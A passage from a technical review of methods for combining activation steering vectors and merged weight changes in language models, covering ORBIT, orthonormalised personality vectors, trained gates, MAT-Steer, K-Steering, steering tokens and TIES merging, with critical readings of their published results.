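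Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, rotates the activation towards the wanted traits without changing its length. It consists of a shared basis, a gate for each trait, a rotation, and an optional boost.

ORBIT first builds a basis from two axes per trait. The main axis b is the usual difference of means, rescaled to length 1. The second is the direction in which the paired examples vary most after the main axis is removed. ORBIT then stacks the axes for all the traits and uses singular value decomposition to find orthogonal directions E that span the same space. With two traits, this space has at most four dimensions, compared with several thousand for the full activation.

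While the model generates, the software calculates a gate for each trait k from the current activation h:

gₖ = max(0, −h · bₖ)

If the activation already leans towards the trait, the gate is 0. If it leans away, the gate grows with the distance. The target direction is the sum of the main axes weighted by their gates, rescaled to length 1:

t = Σ gₖbₖ / ‖Σ gₖbₖ‖

The software then splits h into the part inside the shared space, h_in = EEᵀh, and the remainder. It points the inside part along t without changing its length, and adds the remainder back:

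h′ = ‖h_in‖t + (h − h_in)

To suppress a trait, the operator reverses its main axis. If every gate is shut, the activation passes through unchanged.

The two-dimensional example needs only the main axes. The chatbot should be less sycophantic and warmer, so the wanted directions are −s = (−1, 0) and w = (0.8, 0.6). Take an activation of (1, −3), which has length 3.16. Its dot product with each wanted direction is −1, so both gates are 1. The weighted sum of the two directions is therefore (−0.2, 0.6). Rescaling this sum to the activation's length gives (−1, 3), which has a dot product of +1 with both wanted directions. Plain addition would need vectors ten times as strong to reach the same point.

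A shut gate prevents rotations aimed at its own trait, but a rotation aimed at another trait can still change it. For example, the activation (−1, −3) is cold but already leans away from sycophancy. Only the warmth gate opens, so the rotation keeps the activation's length and points it along w, giving (2.5, 1.9), which leans strongly towards sycophancy. ORBIT acts twice in every layer, so a later gate may correct the error, but if the aims are strongly opposed, the corrections could repeatedly undo each other.

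Rotation has little effect if the activation has only a small component inside the shared space, because there is little to turn. The boost deals with this by adding

α_boost Σ gₖδₖ

where δₖ is the difference of means for trait k, projected onto that trait's two axes. One of those axes is the difference of means, so the projection changes nothing, and the boost amounts to ordinary steering-vector addition weighted by the gates. It also means that boosted activations no longer keep their original length.

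The boost accounts for much of the increase in trait scores. In a sweep over pairs of traits on Qwen 2.5 7B, the average trait score was about 1.7 out of 10 without steering. Rotation alone raised it to 2.4, and adding the boost at its standard size raised it to 3.5. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.1, but coherence fell from 82 to 57 out of 100. Ghasemi and colleagues describe the operating range as wide and stable, which fits the settings below the standard size better than those above it.

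### Results for one, two and three traits

Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with plain addition on two sets of prompts. ToneBank covers expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise tones. TraitFactory covers deeper dispositions, of which they used deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. They tested every combination of one, two and three traits from each set on three models, and GPT-4o mini rated each target trait from 0 to 10.

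An average score can look good when one trait rises a lot and another falls. To expose this, they report a geometric gain. If Δₖ is the change in trait k's score and K is the number of traits,

G = ±(|Δ₁| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

with a plus sign only if every trait improved. Gains of 4 and 1 give G = 2, whereas gains of 2.5 and 2.5 give 2.5, so the metric rewards balance. It behaves oddly once a trait gets worse. Changes of +1 and −1 give −1, but +4 and −1 give −2, even though the second result is plainly better. Below zero, then, the size of the number means little.

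Each cell in the table gives the geometric gain for plain addition and then for ORBIT.

| Model and prompts | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ToneBank | 2.52 / 2.76 | 0.44 / 0.81 | −0.13 / 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TraitFactory | 2.30 / 4.36 | 0.49 / 2.32 | 0.11 / 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ToneBank | 3.31 / 3.30 | 1.18 / 1.42 | −0.02 / 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TraitFactory | 2.84 / 3.13 | 0.23 / 1.29 | 0.06 / 0.61 |
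| Llama 3.1 8B, ToneBank | 2.54 / 2.94 | 0.26 / 0.92 | −0.07 / 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TraitFactory | 1.83 / 2.52 | 0.99 / 1.67 | 0.99 / 1.22 |

ORBIT leads in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with its widest margins on TraitFactory. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that traits such as deception and evil are hard to change with ordinary steering. They suggest that rotation can overcome this because it keeps the activation's length unchanged and can therefore be applied at every layer, whereas plain addition was applied at only one.

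But ORBIT's gains still decline as traits are added. On Llama 3.2 3B, its average gain for tones fell from 2.76 with one tone to 0.02 with three. A positive average doesn't show that every trait improved, though Ghasemi and colleagues take it as confirmation that they all did. With three tones on that model, the weakest tone got worse by 0.99 points on average, the same as under plain addition. Across the three models, ORBIT improved only 39% to 48% of the targeted tones when it steered three at once.

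Plain addition also scored slightly higher than ORBIT on average for three tones, both on Qwen (5.62 against 5.59) and on Llama 3.1 8B (5.74 against 5.65). On Llama, it also improved a slightly larger share of the targeted tones (40% against 39%). ORBIT can't be relied on to make a company's replies concise, expert and empathetic all at once.

The reported gains need some caution. With one trait, the formula for gain is just the rise in score. On TraitFactory, ORBIT raised the average score of Llama 3.2 3B from 1.43 to 3.99, a rise of 2.56, but the reported gain is 4.36. The published figures must involve some further selection or averaging, so small differences between them aren't reliable. The judge's scores also aren't comparable across columns. Unsteered replies from the same model averaged 3.80 when the judge rated one tone and 5.22 when it rated three, although both averages cover the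 same five tones.

Plain addition may also have been at a disadvantage. For each combination, the researchers searched for the largest strength that kept the text coherent. Their search adjusts one number at a time, so the vectors in a combination apparently shared a strength, and the longest one could dominate. They didn't compare ORBIT with vectors whose strengths were tuned individually.

To find out whether the shared space matters, they also combined single-trait rotations in simpler ways. They added the changes from separate rotations, averaged them, applied the rotations one after another, and applied them in turn while keeping only the part of each change orthogonal to the previous trait's axes. For empathy and sycophancy on Llama 3.2 3B, none of these methods raised sycophancy more than 0.06 above its unsteered score of 1.94, and empathy rose from 6.75 to at most 7.56. ORBIT raised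 sycophancy to 3.44 and empathy to 8.75. Order also affected the results when they applied the rotations in sequence, with empathy at 7.31 when its rotation came last and 6.75 when it came first.

ORBIT's lead was much smaller for the concise and expert tones, whose vectors point in opposing directions. It scored 6.38 for conciseness and 7.69 for expertise, while simple averaging scored 6.13 and 7.69. All of these scores are multiples of 1/16, rounded to two decimals, which suggests that each is an average over only 16 replies. The 0.25 difference in conciseness would then amount to four rating points in total. The simpler methods also used only rotation, without ORBIT's boost, so the comparison doesn't show that the shared space alone caused the difference.

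Another test comes close to what the customer-service company wants. Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards helpful, coherent and concise answers on 500 ordinary prompts, without the boost. On a scale from 0 to 4, helpfulness stayed at 3.47, coherence rose from 3.68 to 3.76, and verbosity fell from 2.71 to 2.50. Steering for three aims at once without making any of them worse is a good result, but the replies became only slightly shorter. The test didn't include the obvious comparison, a prompt asking for brevity.

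### Personality traits after orthonormalisation

All these methods are based on the assumption that separating vectors separates behaviours. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested that assumption on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They built a vector for each trait in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, then reduced the overlap between the vectors by different amounts, from removing half of any large overlap to full orthonormalisation, which makes all the vectors mutually orthogonal and of length 1.

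The full version used a symmetric method, in which the order of the vectors doesn't matter. It turns all the vectors away from one another at once, instead of leaving one unchanged and altering the rest. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, s and w are 37 degrees apart, and the method turns each of them outwards by about 27 degrees. Each then has a cosine of 0.89 with its original direction. Under Gram–Schmidt, the cosine would be 1 for s and only 0.6 for w.

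The researchers steered one trait at a time, up and then down, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table gives the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down on Llama, with the most affected other trait in brackets.

| Steered trait | Effect on that trait, original → orthonormal | Largest effect on another trait, original → orthonormal |
|---|---|---|
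| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | −3.5 (neuroticism) → −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) → 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) → −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) → −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) → −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The orthonormal vectors had pairwise cosines of essentially zero, but the off-target effects were still about as large as the intended ones. On average, the largest off-target effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 on Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 on Ministral.

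Part of the explanation may be that the vectors didn't change much. After full orthonormalisation they kept 83% to 94% of their original signal, by the researchers' measure, so one would expect similar behaviour. The traits may also be hard to separate in text. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broad social axis, since raising openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism. A judge who reads a curious, cheerful reply will probably also rate it as outgoing and calm, whichever vector produced it.

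Two of the paper's other findings are less secure. On Llama, Gram–Schmidt appeared to reverse conscientiousness and extraversion, so that steering towards either trait reduced it by about 3 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the method processes the vectors, but the QR routine they used is a likelier cause. Standard versions of it can return a vector with its sign flipped, which would explain why they report that one vector kept −1.00 of its signal. Subtracting a component can't reverse a vector, because w′ · w always equals ‖w′‖², which is never negative. Anyone who orthogonalises vectors with such a routine should take the dot product of each result with the original and flip the result back if it is negative.

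They also conclude that orthogonalising makes text less fluent. For extraversion, for instance, their fluency scores fell from 4.9 (steered up) and 4.3 (steered down) to 3.8 and 3.6. But the higher scores come from an earlier paper by the same group, not from a matched run. Fluency fell for every trait under every scheme, even though the milder schemes left at least one vector unchanged. Orthogonalisation can't explain the drop for an unchanged vector, so at least some of the overall drop probably reflects a difference between the two sets of measurements.

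Feng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same five traits. They found that their vectors were approximately orthogonal, apart from natural opposites and a few pairs such as nervous and careless, and that adding and subtracting them changed questionnaire scores as expected. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and colleagues' main results show scores for the traits each combination was meant to change, whereas Bhandari and colleagues looked for the largest change in any other trait. Outgoing and compassionate vectors can raise extraversion and agreeableness as intended and still lower neuroticism. Feng and colleagues also built their vectors from prompts written to bring out or suppress one trait, while Bhandari and colleagues used text labelled high or low on each trait, which may contain more of the correlations found in ordinary writing.

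Bhandari and colleagues never steered two traits together, so their results don't show whether orthonormal vectors interact less when combined. The results are still the most direct evidence that making vectors orthogonal doesn't remove off-target effects, which alone can ruin a combination.

### What orthogonal vectors guarantee

If two steering vectors are orthogonal at one layer, adding either one there does not change the activation's component along the other. This guarantee applies only to that layer, not to the text the model generates.

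Steering vectors made orthogonal at one layer can overlap again after the next. Suppose the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.5, 1). The two inputs are orthogonal, but the outputs have a cosine of 0.45. Real layers are also nonlinear, which can make orthogonal vectors interact. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders* addresses the problem by training each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted.

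Making one steering vector orthogonal to another may also protect the wrong direction. The difference of means for honesty separates honest from dishonest examples, but the later layers may use a different direction for honesty. Making the conciseness vector orthogonal to the difference of means would not protect that other direction. This would fit Ong and colleagues' finding that cosine similarity explains little of the variation in side effects. If this explanation is right, removing overlap can't be expected to prevent most side effects.

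Subtracting overlap and setting positions both keep the change within the space spanned by the single-trait vectors, so neither method can add anything those vectors lack. Zai and colleagues found that vectors built directly for two traits at once lie partly outside that space. A pair's own single-trait vectors approximated its joint vector better than unrelated vectors did, but no choice of coordinates inside the space can reproduce the part of the joint vector that lies outside it. ORBIT's extra axis for each trait widens the space somewhat. If a joint target matters enough, building a vector from examples that show both traits may be simpler than separating two vectors and recombining them.

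Orthogonalising is therefore a poor default for the customer-service company, but it could help with a particular pair of vectors. If the honesty and conciseness vectors overlap and plain addition weakens the effect of one, the company could keep the honesty vector unchanged and subtract from the conciseness vector its component along the honesty vector. This produces a new, shorter conciseness vector, so the old strength no longer applies. The company would need to run a new strength sweep and add a row to the table of side effects before combining this vector with anything else.

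## Training gates, classifiers and tokens to combine controls

In the methods covered so far, an operator builds each steering vector separately and finds out afterwards whether they work together. The operator can instead train with all the controls switched on, adjusting them until the combined output is right. This takes labelled examples and computing time, and the operator often has to repeat it when the list of behaviours changes.

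### What training the combination adds

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, give the clearest measure of the gain, because they kept the steering vectors fixed and trained only the strengths. They built an ordinary difference-of-means vector for each behaviour at every layer. Each vector has a gate, a formula that sets its strength from the current activation h:

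α = w · h + b

Training finds the w and b that make the model most likely to produce a set of example replies showing the behaviour. A penalty keeps α close to the best constant strength, because without it the gates can shrink to almost zero.

To steer two behaviours at once, the software adds both vectors at every layer, each at the strength set by its gate. The researchers tested 126 pairs on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair combined one of nine languages with a behaviour such as formality, humour or refusal. The score is a harmonic mean of success at each of the two aims and, usually, the relevance of the reply.

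| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt, no steering | 72.4 |
| Constant strengths, tuned for each vector alone | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| One gate frozen, the other trained with both active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates trained separately and gates trained together use the same vectors and formula, so the 17.7-point gain comes from training them together. Part of the gain may come from each gate adapting to activations that the other vector has already shifted. But the joint training also used replies that show both behaviours at once, which were not used to train the separate gates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The gain was larger where separate gates had done badly, at 29 points for pairs that included Japanese and 11 for pairs that included English.

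Joint training reduced the damage to general ability but didn't remove it. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant steering strengths.

### How MAT-Steer works

MAT-Steer trains the steering vectors as well as the gates. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, designed it to act only on the tokens that need correcting. At one layer, it changes each token's activation a to

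f(a) = a + Σ Gₜ(a)θₜ, where Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ · a + bₜ)

Here θₜ is the vector for attribute t, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the word "harmed" invites a biased answer. Suppose wₜ · a + bₜ is 2 for that word and −3 for "the". The bias gate is then 0.88 for "harmed", which receives most of the bias vector, but only 0.05 for "the". Finally, the software rescales the activation to its original length.

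For each attribute, training needs a set of desired replies and a set of undesired ones, which don't have to answer the same prompts. The main part of the loss, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares desired activations p with undesired activations n after steering:

MMD = mean k(p, p′) + mean k(f(n), f(n′)) − 2 × mean k(p, f(n))

The function k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²) is close to 1 for nearby activations and close to 0 for distant ones, with s setting the scale. The loss is zero when the two sets have the same distribution, and it can detect differences that averages miss. For example, if the desired activations lie at −1 and +1 and the undesired ones all lie at 0, both averages are 0, so a difference of means gives no vector, but the MMD with s = 1 is 0.35.

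The rest of the loss consists of penalties meant to limit interference:

- Σ Gₜ(p)², summed over desired activations, keeps the gates nearly shut on text that is already acceptable.
- Σ |Gₜ(n)|, summed over undesired activations, encourages sparsity, so that few vectors act strongly on any one token.
- Σ cos(θₜ, θᵤ)², summed over pairs of vectors, pushes them towards being orthogonal but tolerates some overlap.

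Nguyen and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 for these penalties. On the question-answering tests, the best weights were 0.9 for each of the two gate penalties and 0.1 for the orthogonality penalty.

### MAT-Steer's results on truthfulness, toxicity and bias

The researchers trained MAT-Steer for all three attributes together and applied it at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Toxigen (toxic statements about groups) and BBQ (stereotypes).

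| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.0 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| LITO, the strongest rival steering method | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer improved all three attributes and beat every alternative. But the researchers didn't report results on these tests for MAT-Steer trained on one attribute at a time, so the results don't show how much the attributes interfere or how much training them together helped.

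They did remove parts of the method in turn and measure TruthfulQA again.

| Version | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| MMD loss only | 53.8 |
| All parts | 61.9 |
| Without the penalty on desired text | 57.4 |
| Without the sparsity penalty | 58.1 |
| Without the orthogonality penalty | 59.7 |
| Without rescaling to the original length | 59.9 |

Keeping the gates shut on acceptable text mattered most. The orthogonality penalty mattered less than either gate penalty, and adding it to the MMD loss alone raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. This fits the weak results for orthogonal vectors elsewhere. However, the penalty is meant to stop one attribute from harming another, so a test of truthfulness alone could miss most of its benefit.

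The gates seem to respond to the right text. On 100 toxic sentences from a separate dataset, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14. On 100 neutral sentences, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. Steering turned 86% of the toxic sentences neutral. Another comparison, meant to show that steering only the right tokens works better than steering all of them, is less reliable because its table is labelled as Llama but its baseline scores are the ones the paper reports elsewhere for Qwen.

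Nguyen and colleagues also applied MAT-Steer on top of prompt examples and two kinds of fine-tuning, and published enough scores to calculate interactions. MAT-Steer alone added 12.0 points on TruthfulQA, 9.5 on Toxigen and 8.6 on BBQ. On top of another method, it added between 7.0 and 7.5 points in all nine cases, a surprisingly narrow range for three such different tests. The interaction contrasts are therefore all negative, from −1.4 to −4.7. Even so, eight of the nine combinations scored higher than either method alone.

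*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, MSRS, which gives each attribute several directions instead of one. MSRS first finds directions that all the attributes share, then finds a separate orthogonal set for each attribute. Attributes whose activations vary in more ways get more directions. A small trained network sets how much of each direction to use on each token. On Llama 3 8B, MSRS raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.6 to 56.3 and BBQ accuracy from 0.608 to 0.645.

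### Following the gradient of a shared classifier

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replace separate vectors with one classifier, a method they call K-Steering. The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It takes an activation and gives a score for each label, such as "casual" or "expert". To steer, the software computes

L(a) = (average score of unwanted labels) − (average score of wanted labels)

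a′ = a − α∇L(a)

Moving against the gradient ∇L decreases L fastest, which raises the wanted scores and lowers the unwanted ones. After training, an operator can ask for any combination of the labels, but adding a new label requires retraining the classifier.

The classifier's hidden layers let the steering direction vary with the activation. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and K-Steering would add an average of fixed vectors. But because L averages the scores, its gradient for two wanted labels is still the average of their separate gradients. Oozeer and colleagues took a single step in their main tests, which averages two vectors but recalculates them for each activation. The method can respond to the effects of its own changes only if it takes several steps.

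Oozeer and colleagues measured success by training another classifier on the model's final layer and recording how much steering raised the probability of the wanted labels. For conversational tones on OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised it by 0.37 with one tone, 0.21 with two and 0.09 with three. Averaged steering vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. For pairs of tones on Mistral 7B, averaged vectors raised it by 0.12 and K-Steering by 0.09, although the researchers report that K-Steering did better on every model.

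This measure also favours K-Steering. The scoring classifier has the same design as the one that K-Steering follows, so a change to the activations could raise both classifiers' scores without much effect on the text. When a language model judged the text instead, it agreed with the scoring classifier in only 10 of 15 cases, even though the researchers had picked the combinations with the largest gaps. With three labels at once, averaged vectors won three of the five comparisons. Neither method clearly won when both steered every layer.

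K-Steering did not appear to harm general knowledge. On a 171-question test, both models had the same average accuracy with steering as without it, to three decimal places, whether K-Steering applied one, two or three tones. This could mean that the method is well targeted, or that it barely changed the models on those questions.

### Training a token that means "and"

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* adds a new input token for each behaviour and trains only that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model receives in place of a word. The model first answers a prompt that includes a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish". Training then adjusts the embedding until the model gives similar next-token probabilities when the token replaces the instruction.

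A composition token goes between two behaviour tokens and works like the word "and". It is trained the same way, on pairs of behaviours, while the behaviour tokens stay frozen.

The researchers used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, length, letter case and number of sentences. They trained the composition token only on pairs drawn from 11 of these behaviours, never on combinations of three, and held back the other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences). The table shows the percentage of replies that met every requirement when a combination included at least one held-back behaviour.

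| Method | Qwen3 8B, pairs | Qwen3 8B, triples | Llama 3 8B, pairs | Llama 3 8B, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 | 67.8 | 40.2 |
| Steering tokens | 76.9 | 59.5 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| Steering tokens and instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 | 76.3 | 52.9 |

The composition token matters. Without it, the behaviour tokens scored 62.1% on pairs and 33.2% on triples with Qwen3 8B. Using the model's ordinary "and" token instead gave 66.4% on pairs and 47.1% on triples.

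The tokens' advantage over written instructions appears on Qwen but mostly disappears on Llama, OLMo and Gemma. A larger Qwen model wrote the training answers, which may have helped the Qwen models, though the researchers didn't test this. Combining tokens with instructions beat instructions alone on all seven models tested, so the tokens may be most useful as a supplement to a prompt.

With three behaviours, steering tokens were also more sensitive to order than instructions were. On Qwen3 8B, changing the order shifted accuracy by 21 to 26 points for steering tokens and 15 to 18 for instructions. All the behaviours were formal requirements, so the results don't show whether a composition token could combine honesty with low toxicity, where no program can check the answer.

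### Why retests disagree

MAT-Steer, MSRS and K-Steering have all done worse when other groups tested them. The table compares two tests of MAT-Steer and MSRS on Llama 3 8B, one by Jiang and colleagues and one by Ghasemi and colleagues. Both groups steered for helpfulness, coherence and brevity, and had GPT-4o rate each from 0 to 4.

| Test and method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
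|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, no steering | 3.76 | 3.41 | 2.33 |
| Jiang, MAT-Steer | 3.84 | 3.63 | 2.29 |
| Jiang, MSRS | 3.89 | 3.96 | 2.04 |
| Ghasemi, no steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| Ghasemi, MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| Ghasemi, MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |

Both methods improved everything in one test and nothing in the other. Even the unsteered scores differ by about 0.3, so the groups must have used different prompts, generation settings or judging instructions, and scores from the two tests aren't comparable. Each group's method also scored best or nearly best in its own test, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's.

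K-Steering had a similar problem. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Ghasemi and colleagues found that steering towards two traits gave an average trait score of 1.69 out of 10, against 1.66 without steering, and coherence hardly changed. Their classifier had half as many hidden units as the original and trained for 5 passes through the data instead of 30. They also capped the steering strength at 32, while the original search typically went up to 1,024. Since the search keeps the largest strength that leaves the text coherent, the unchanged coherence suggests that the cap was too low. The cap can't be the whole explanation, though, because on Llama 3.2 3B, K-Steering cut coherence from 93 to 84 and still raised the trait score by only 0.11.

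Gurgurov and colleagues' comparison is more neutral, because they had no stake in how the older methods ranked. They tuned each method separately and got 43.2 for K-Steering, 48.2 for ORBIT and 49.6 for plain addition. ORBIT beat plain addition in its own paper, but not in this test, which combined a language with a behaviour.

The dispute over MAT-Steer's baselines is harder to settle. Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce MAT-Steer's data split or adapt its code, so they printed its published scores beside their own. Their unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.0 on Toxigen, compared with 48.1 in the MAT-Steer paper. The gaps were smaller on TruthfulQA (63.0 against 49.9) and BBQ (59.5 against 51.8). They used the instruction-tuned version, but that alone doesn't explain the Toxigen gap, because Nguyen and colleagues also tested a chat version, which scored 50.0 before steering.

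The questions are a more likely cause. Ogasawara and colleagues rebuilt each dataset as a choice between two answers. For Toxigen, they paired a statement that human raters had judged clearly toxic with one judged clearly benign, and dropped the statements in between. This probably made the test much easier.

MAT-Steer gained 9.5 points on Toxigen, and the separated-coordinates version of parameterised steering gained 6.0. These gains don't show which method is better, because a model at 89.0 has only 11 points left to gain and the methods were tested on different questions. Ranking them would require testing both on the same questions, with the same model and equal tuning effort.

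A method that fails a retest may still work, but its success depends on details that another competent team didn't reproduce. A deployer who implements it from the paper could fail to reproduce them too.

### When training is worth the cost

The cost depends heavily on what happens when the deployer wants another behaviour.

| Method | Training data | To add a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained gates | 60 replies for each single gate, plus replies showing each combination | Train new gates for every combination that includes it |
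| MAT-Steer | Desired and undesired replies for each attribute | Retrain the vectors and gates together |
| K-Steering | Labelled replies for every behaviour | Retrain the classifier |
| Steering tokens | 50,000 prompts for each behaviour | Train one new token |

Ghasemi and colleagues argue that learned methods need retraining whenever the set of behaviours changes. This is a serious objection to jointly trained gates, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three behaviours have four combinations of two or more, five have 26 and ten have 1,013. The claim is too strong for steering tokens, since the composition token worked with behaviours it had not been trained on.

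Combined controls may need less training data than expected. With a tenth of its TruthfulQA training data, MAT-Steer reached 60.1%, higher than fine-tuning on all of it. Getting example replies that show every wanted behaviour at once is harder. If the behaviours conflict, such replies may be difficult to write, and training can't teach a combination that its examples don't contain.

Training is most attractive when plain addition works poorly, as it might with strongly overlapping vectors. None of these studies tested how the benefit of training changes with overlap, but the larger gains for Japanese suggest that it increases.

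The customer-service company wants the same set of aims met in every conversation, so it needs only one trained combination. It should first try simply adding its vectors, and try a good prompt. If both fall short, it could collect a few hundred replies that are polite, accurate and brief, keep half for testing, and train a gate for each of its existing vectors. A company that lets each customer choose from ten tones would need a new set of gates for every permitted mixture, so it would do better with written instructions, perhaps supplemented by steering tokens.

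## Combining changes to a model's weights

Steering vectors act only while the model runs. Fine-tuning stores its effect in the weights, and an operator can add several of these changes together too. Researchers call each change a task vector. It is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights:

τ = θ_ft − θ₀

To combine several, the operator multiplies each by a strength λ and adds them all to the original weights:

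θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ

Adding a single vector with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A merge produces one ordinary model that runs as fast as the original. The fine-tuned models must share an architecture and normally have to start from the same weights.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the toxic share only to 1.8%.

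Adding task vectors together worked well on image classifiers. A model with two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and the best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Most of the vectors were nearly orthogonal, which Ilharco and colleagues suggested was why they interfered so little. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning reduced the combined model's accuracy more than the specialists'.

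### When weight changes add cleanly

The condition for clean addition is weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) define in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. Each task t has its own set of inputs, and the sets don't overlap. A model f is disentangled if, for every input x that belongs to task t,

f(x; θ₀ + Σ λᵢτᵢ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ)

and if inputs that belong to none of the tasks get the original model's output. Each vector then affects only inputs like those in its own training data.

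The disentanglement error measures how much two task vectors interfere with each other. It is the share of predictions on each task that change when the other task's vector is also added, summed over the two tasks. If adding a digit-reading vector changes 3% of a model's predictions on traffic signs, and adding a traffic-sign vector changes 2% of its predictions on digits, the error is 0.05. In the image model CLIP, the error was small near the original weights but grew when both vectors' strengths exceeded 1. Linear approximations of the model were more disentangled, and fine-tuning one of them raised the average accuracy with eight vectors from 71.4% to 76.5%.

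Behavioural changes mostly fail the condition because they apply to the same inputs. The answer to a customer's question should be honest, brief and polite at once, whereas a photograph shows either a traffic sign or a handwritten digit. The results on images are therefore a poor guide to merging behaviours.

Low cosine similarity between task vectors is a promising sign of weight disentanglement, but it doesn't guarantee it. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors to a common cause, and proposes a training penalty that promotes disentanglement by encouraging orthogonality.

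### Resolving conflicts with TIES

Many merging methods try to resolve conflicts one weight at a time. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) describe a widely used one in *TIES-Merging*. It has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. The default keeps 20%.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the surviving changes and take the sign of the total.
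3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the surviving changes that have the elected sign.

The operator then multiplies the merged vector by a strength and adds it to the original weights.

Suppose the customer-service company has task vectors for honesty, conciseness and low toxicity, and the model has only three weights. Trimming keeps the two largest changes in each vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
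|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.8 | 0.1 (trimmed) | −0.6 |
| Conciseness | −0.5 | 0.1 (trimmed) | −0.4 |
| Low toxicity | 0.1 (trimmed) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Plain average | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

For weight 1, the surviving changes add up to a positive number (+0.3), so TIES keeps the honesty vector's +0.8 and drops the conciseness vector's −0.5. Only the toxicity vector makes a large change to weight 2. The plain average reduces that change to 0.37, while TIES keeps all of it. For weight 3, the total is negative (−0.7), so TIES averages −0.6 and −0.4 and drops the +0.3.

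Trimming is fairly safe, since Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of changes barely affected the performance of eleven separate models. Electing a sign is riskier. In the example, making the model more concise required lowering weight 1, but TIES raises it by 0.8. If that weight matters for both behaviours, TIES favours honesty over conciseness rather than removing the conflict between them.

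On the text model T5-large, merging with TIES worked better than simpler merging methods but worse than ordinary training. Separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8% on their own tasks, and one model trained on all the tasks' data scored 88.1%. Merging with TIES scored 76.9%, compared with 73.3% for plain addition of task vectors and 59.6% for simple averaging. On the smaller T5-base, TIES with its default settings scored 69.7%, lower than plain addition at 73.2%.

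### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

A deployer who has training data for every aim can either merge separate models or train one model on all the data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using ten datasets of preferred and rejected replies. For merging, they trained five models, one each on data about helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness, then merged them in 13 ways. For mixing, they trained one model on data from all the sets, choosing the proportions or filtering the examples in three ways.

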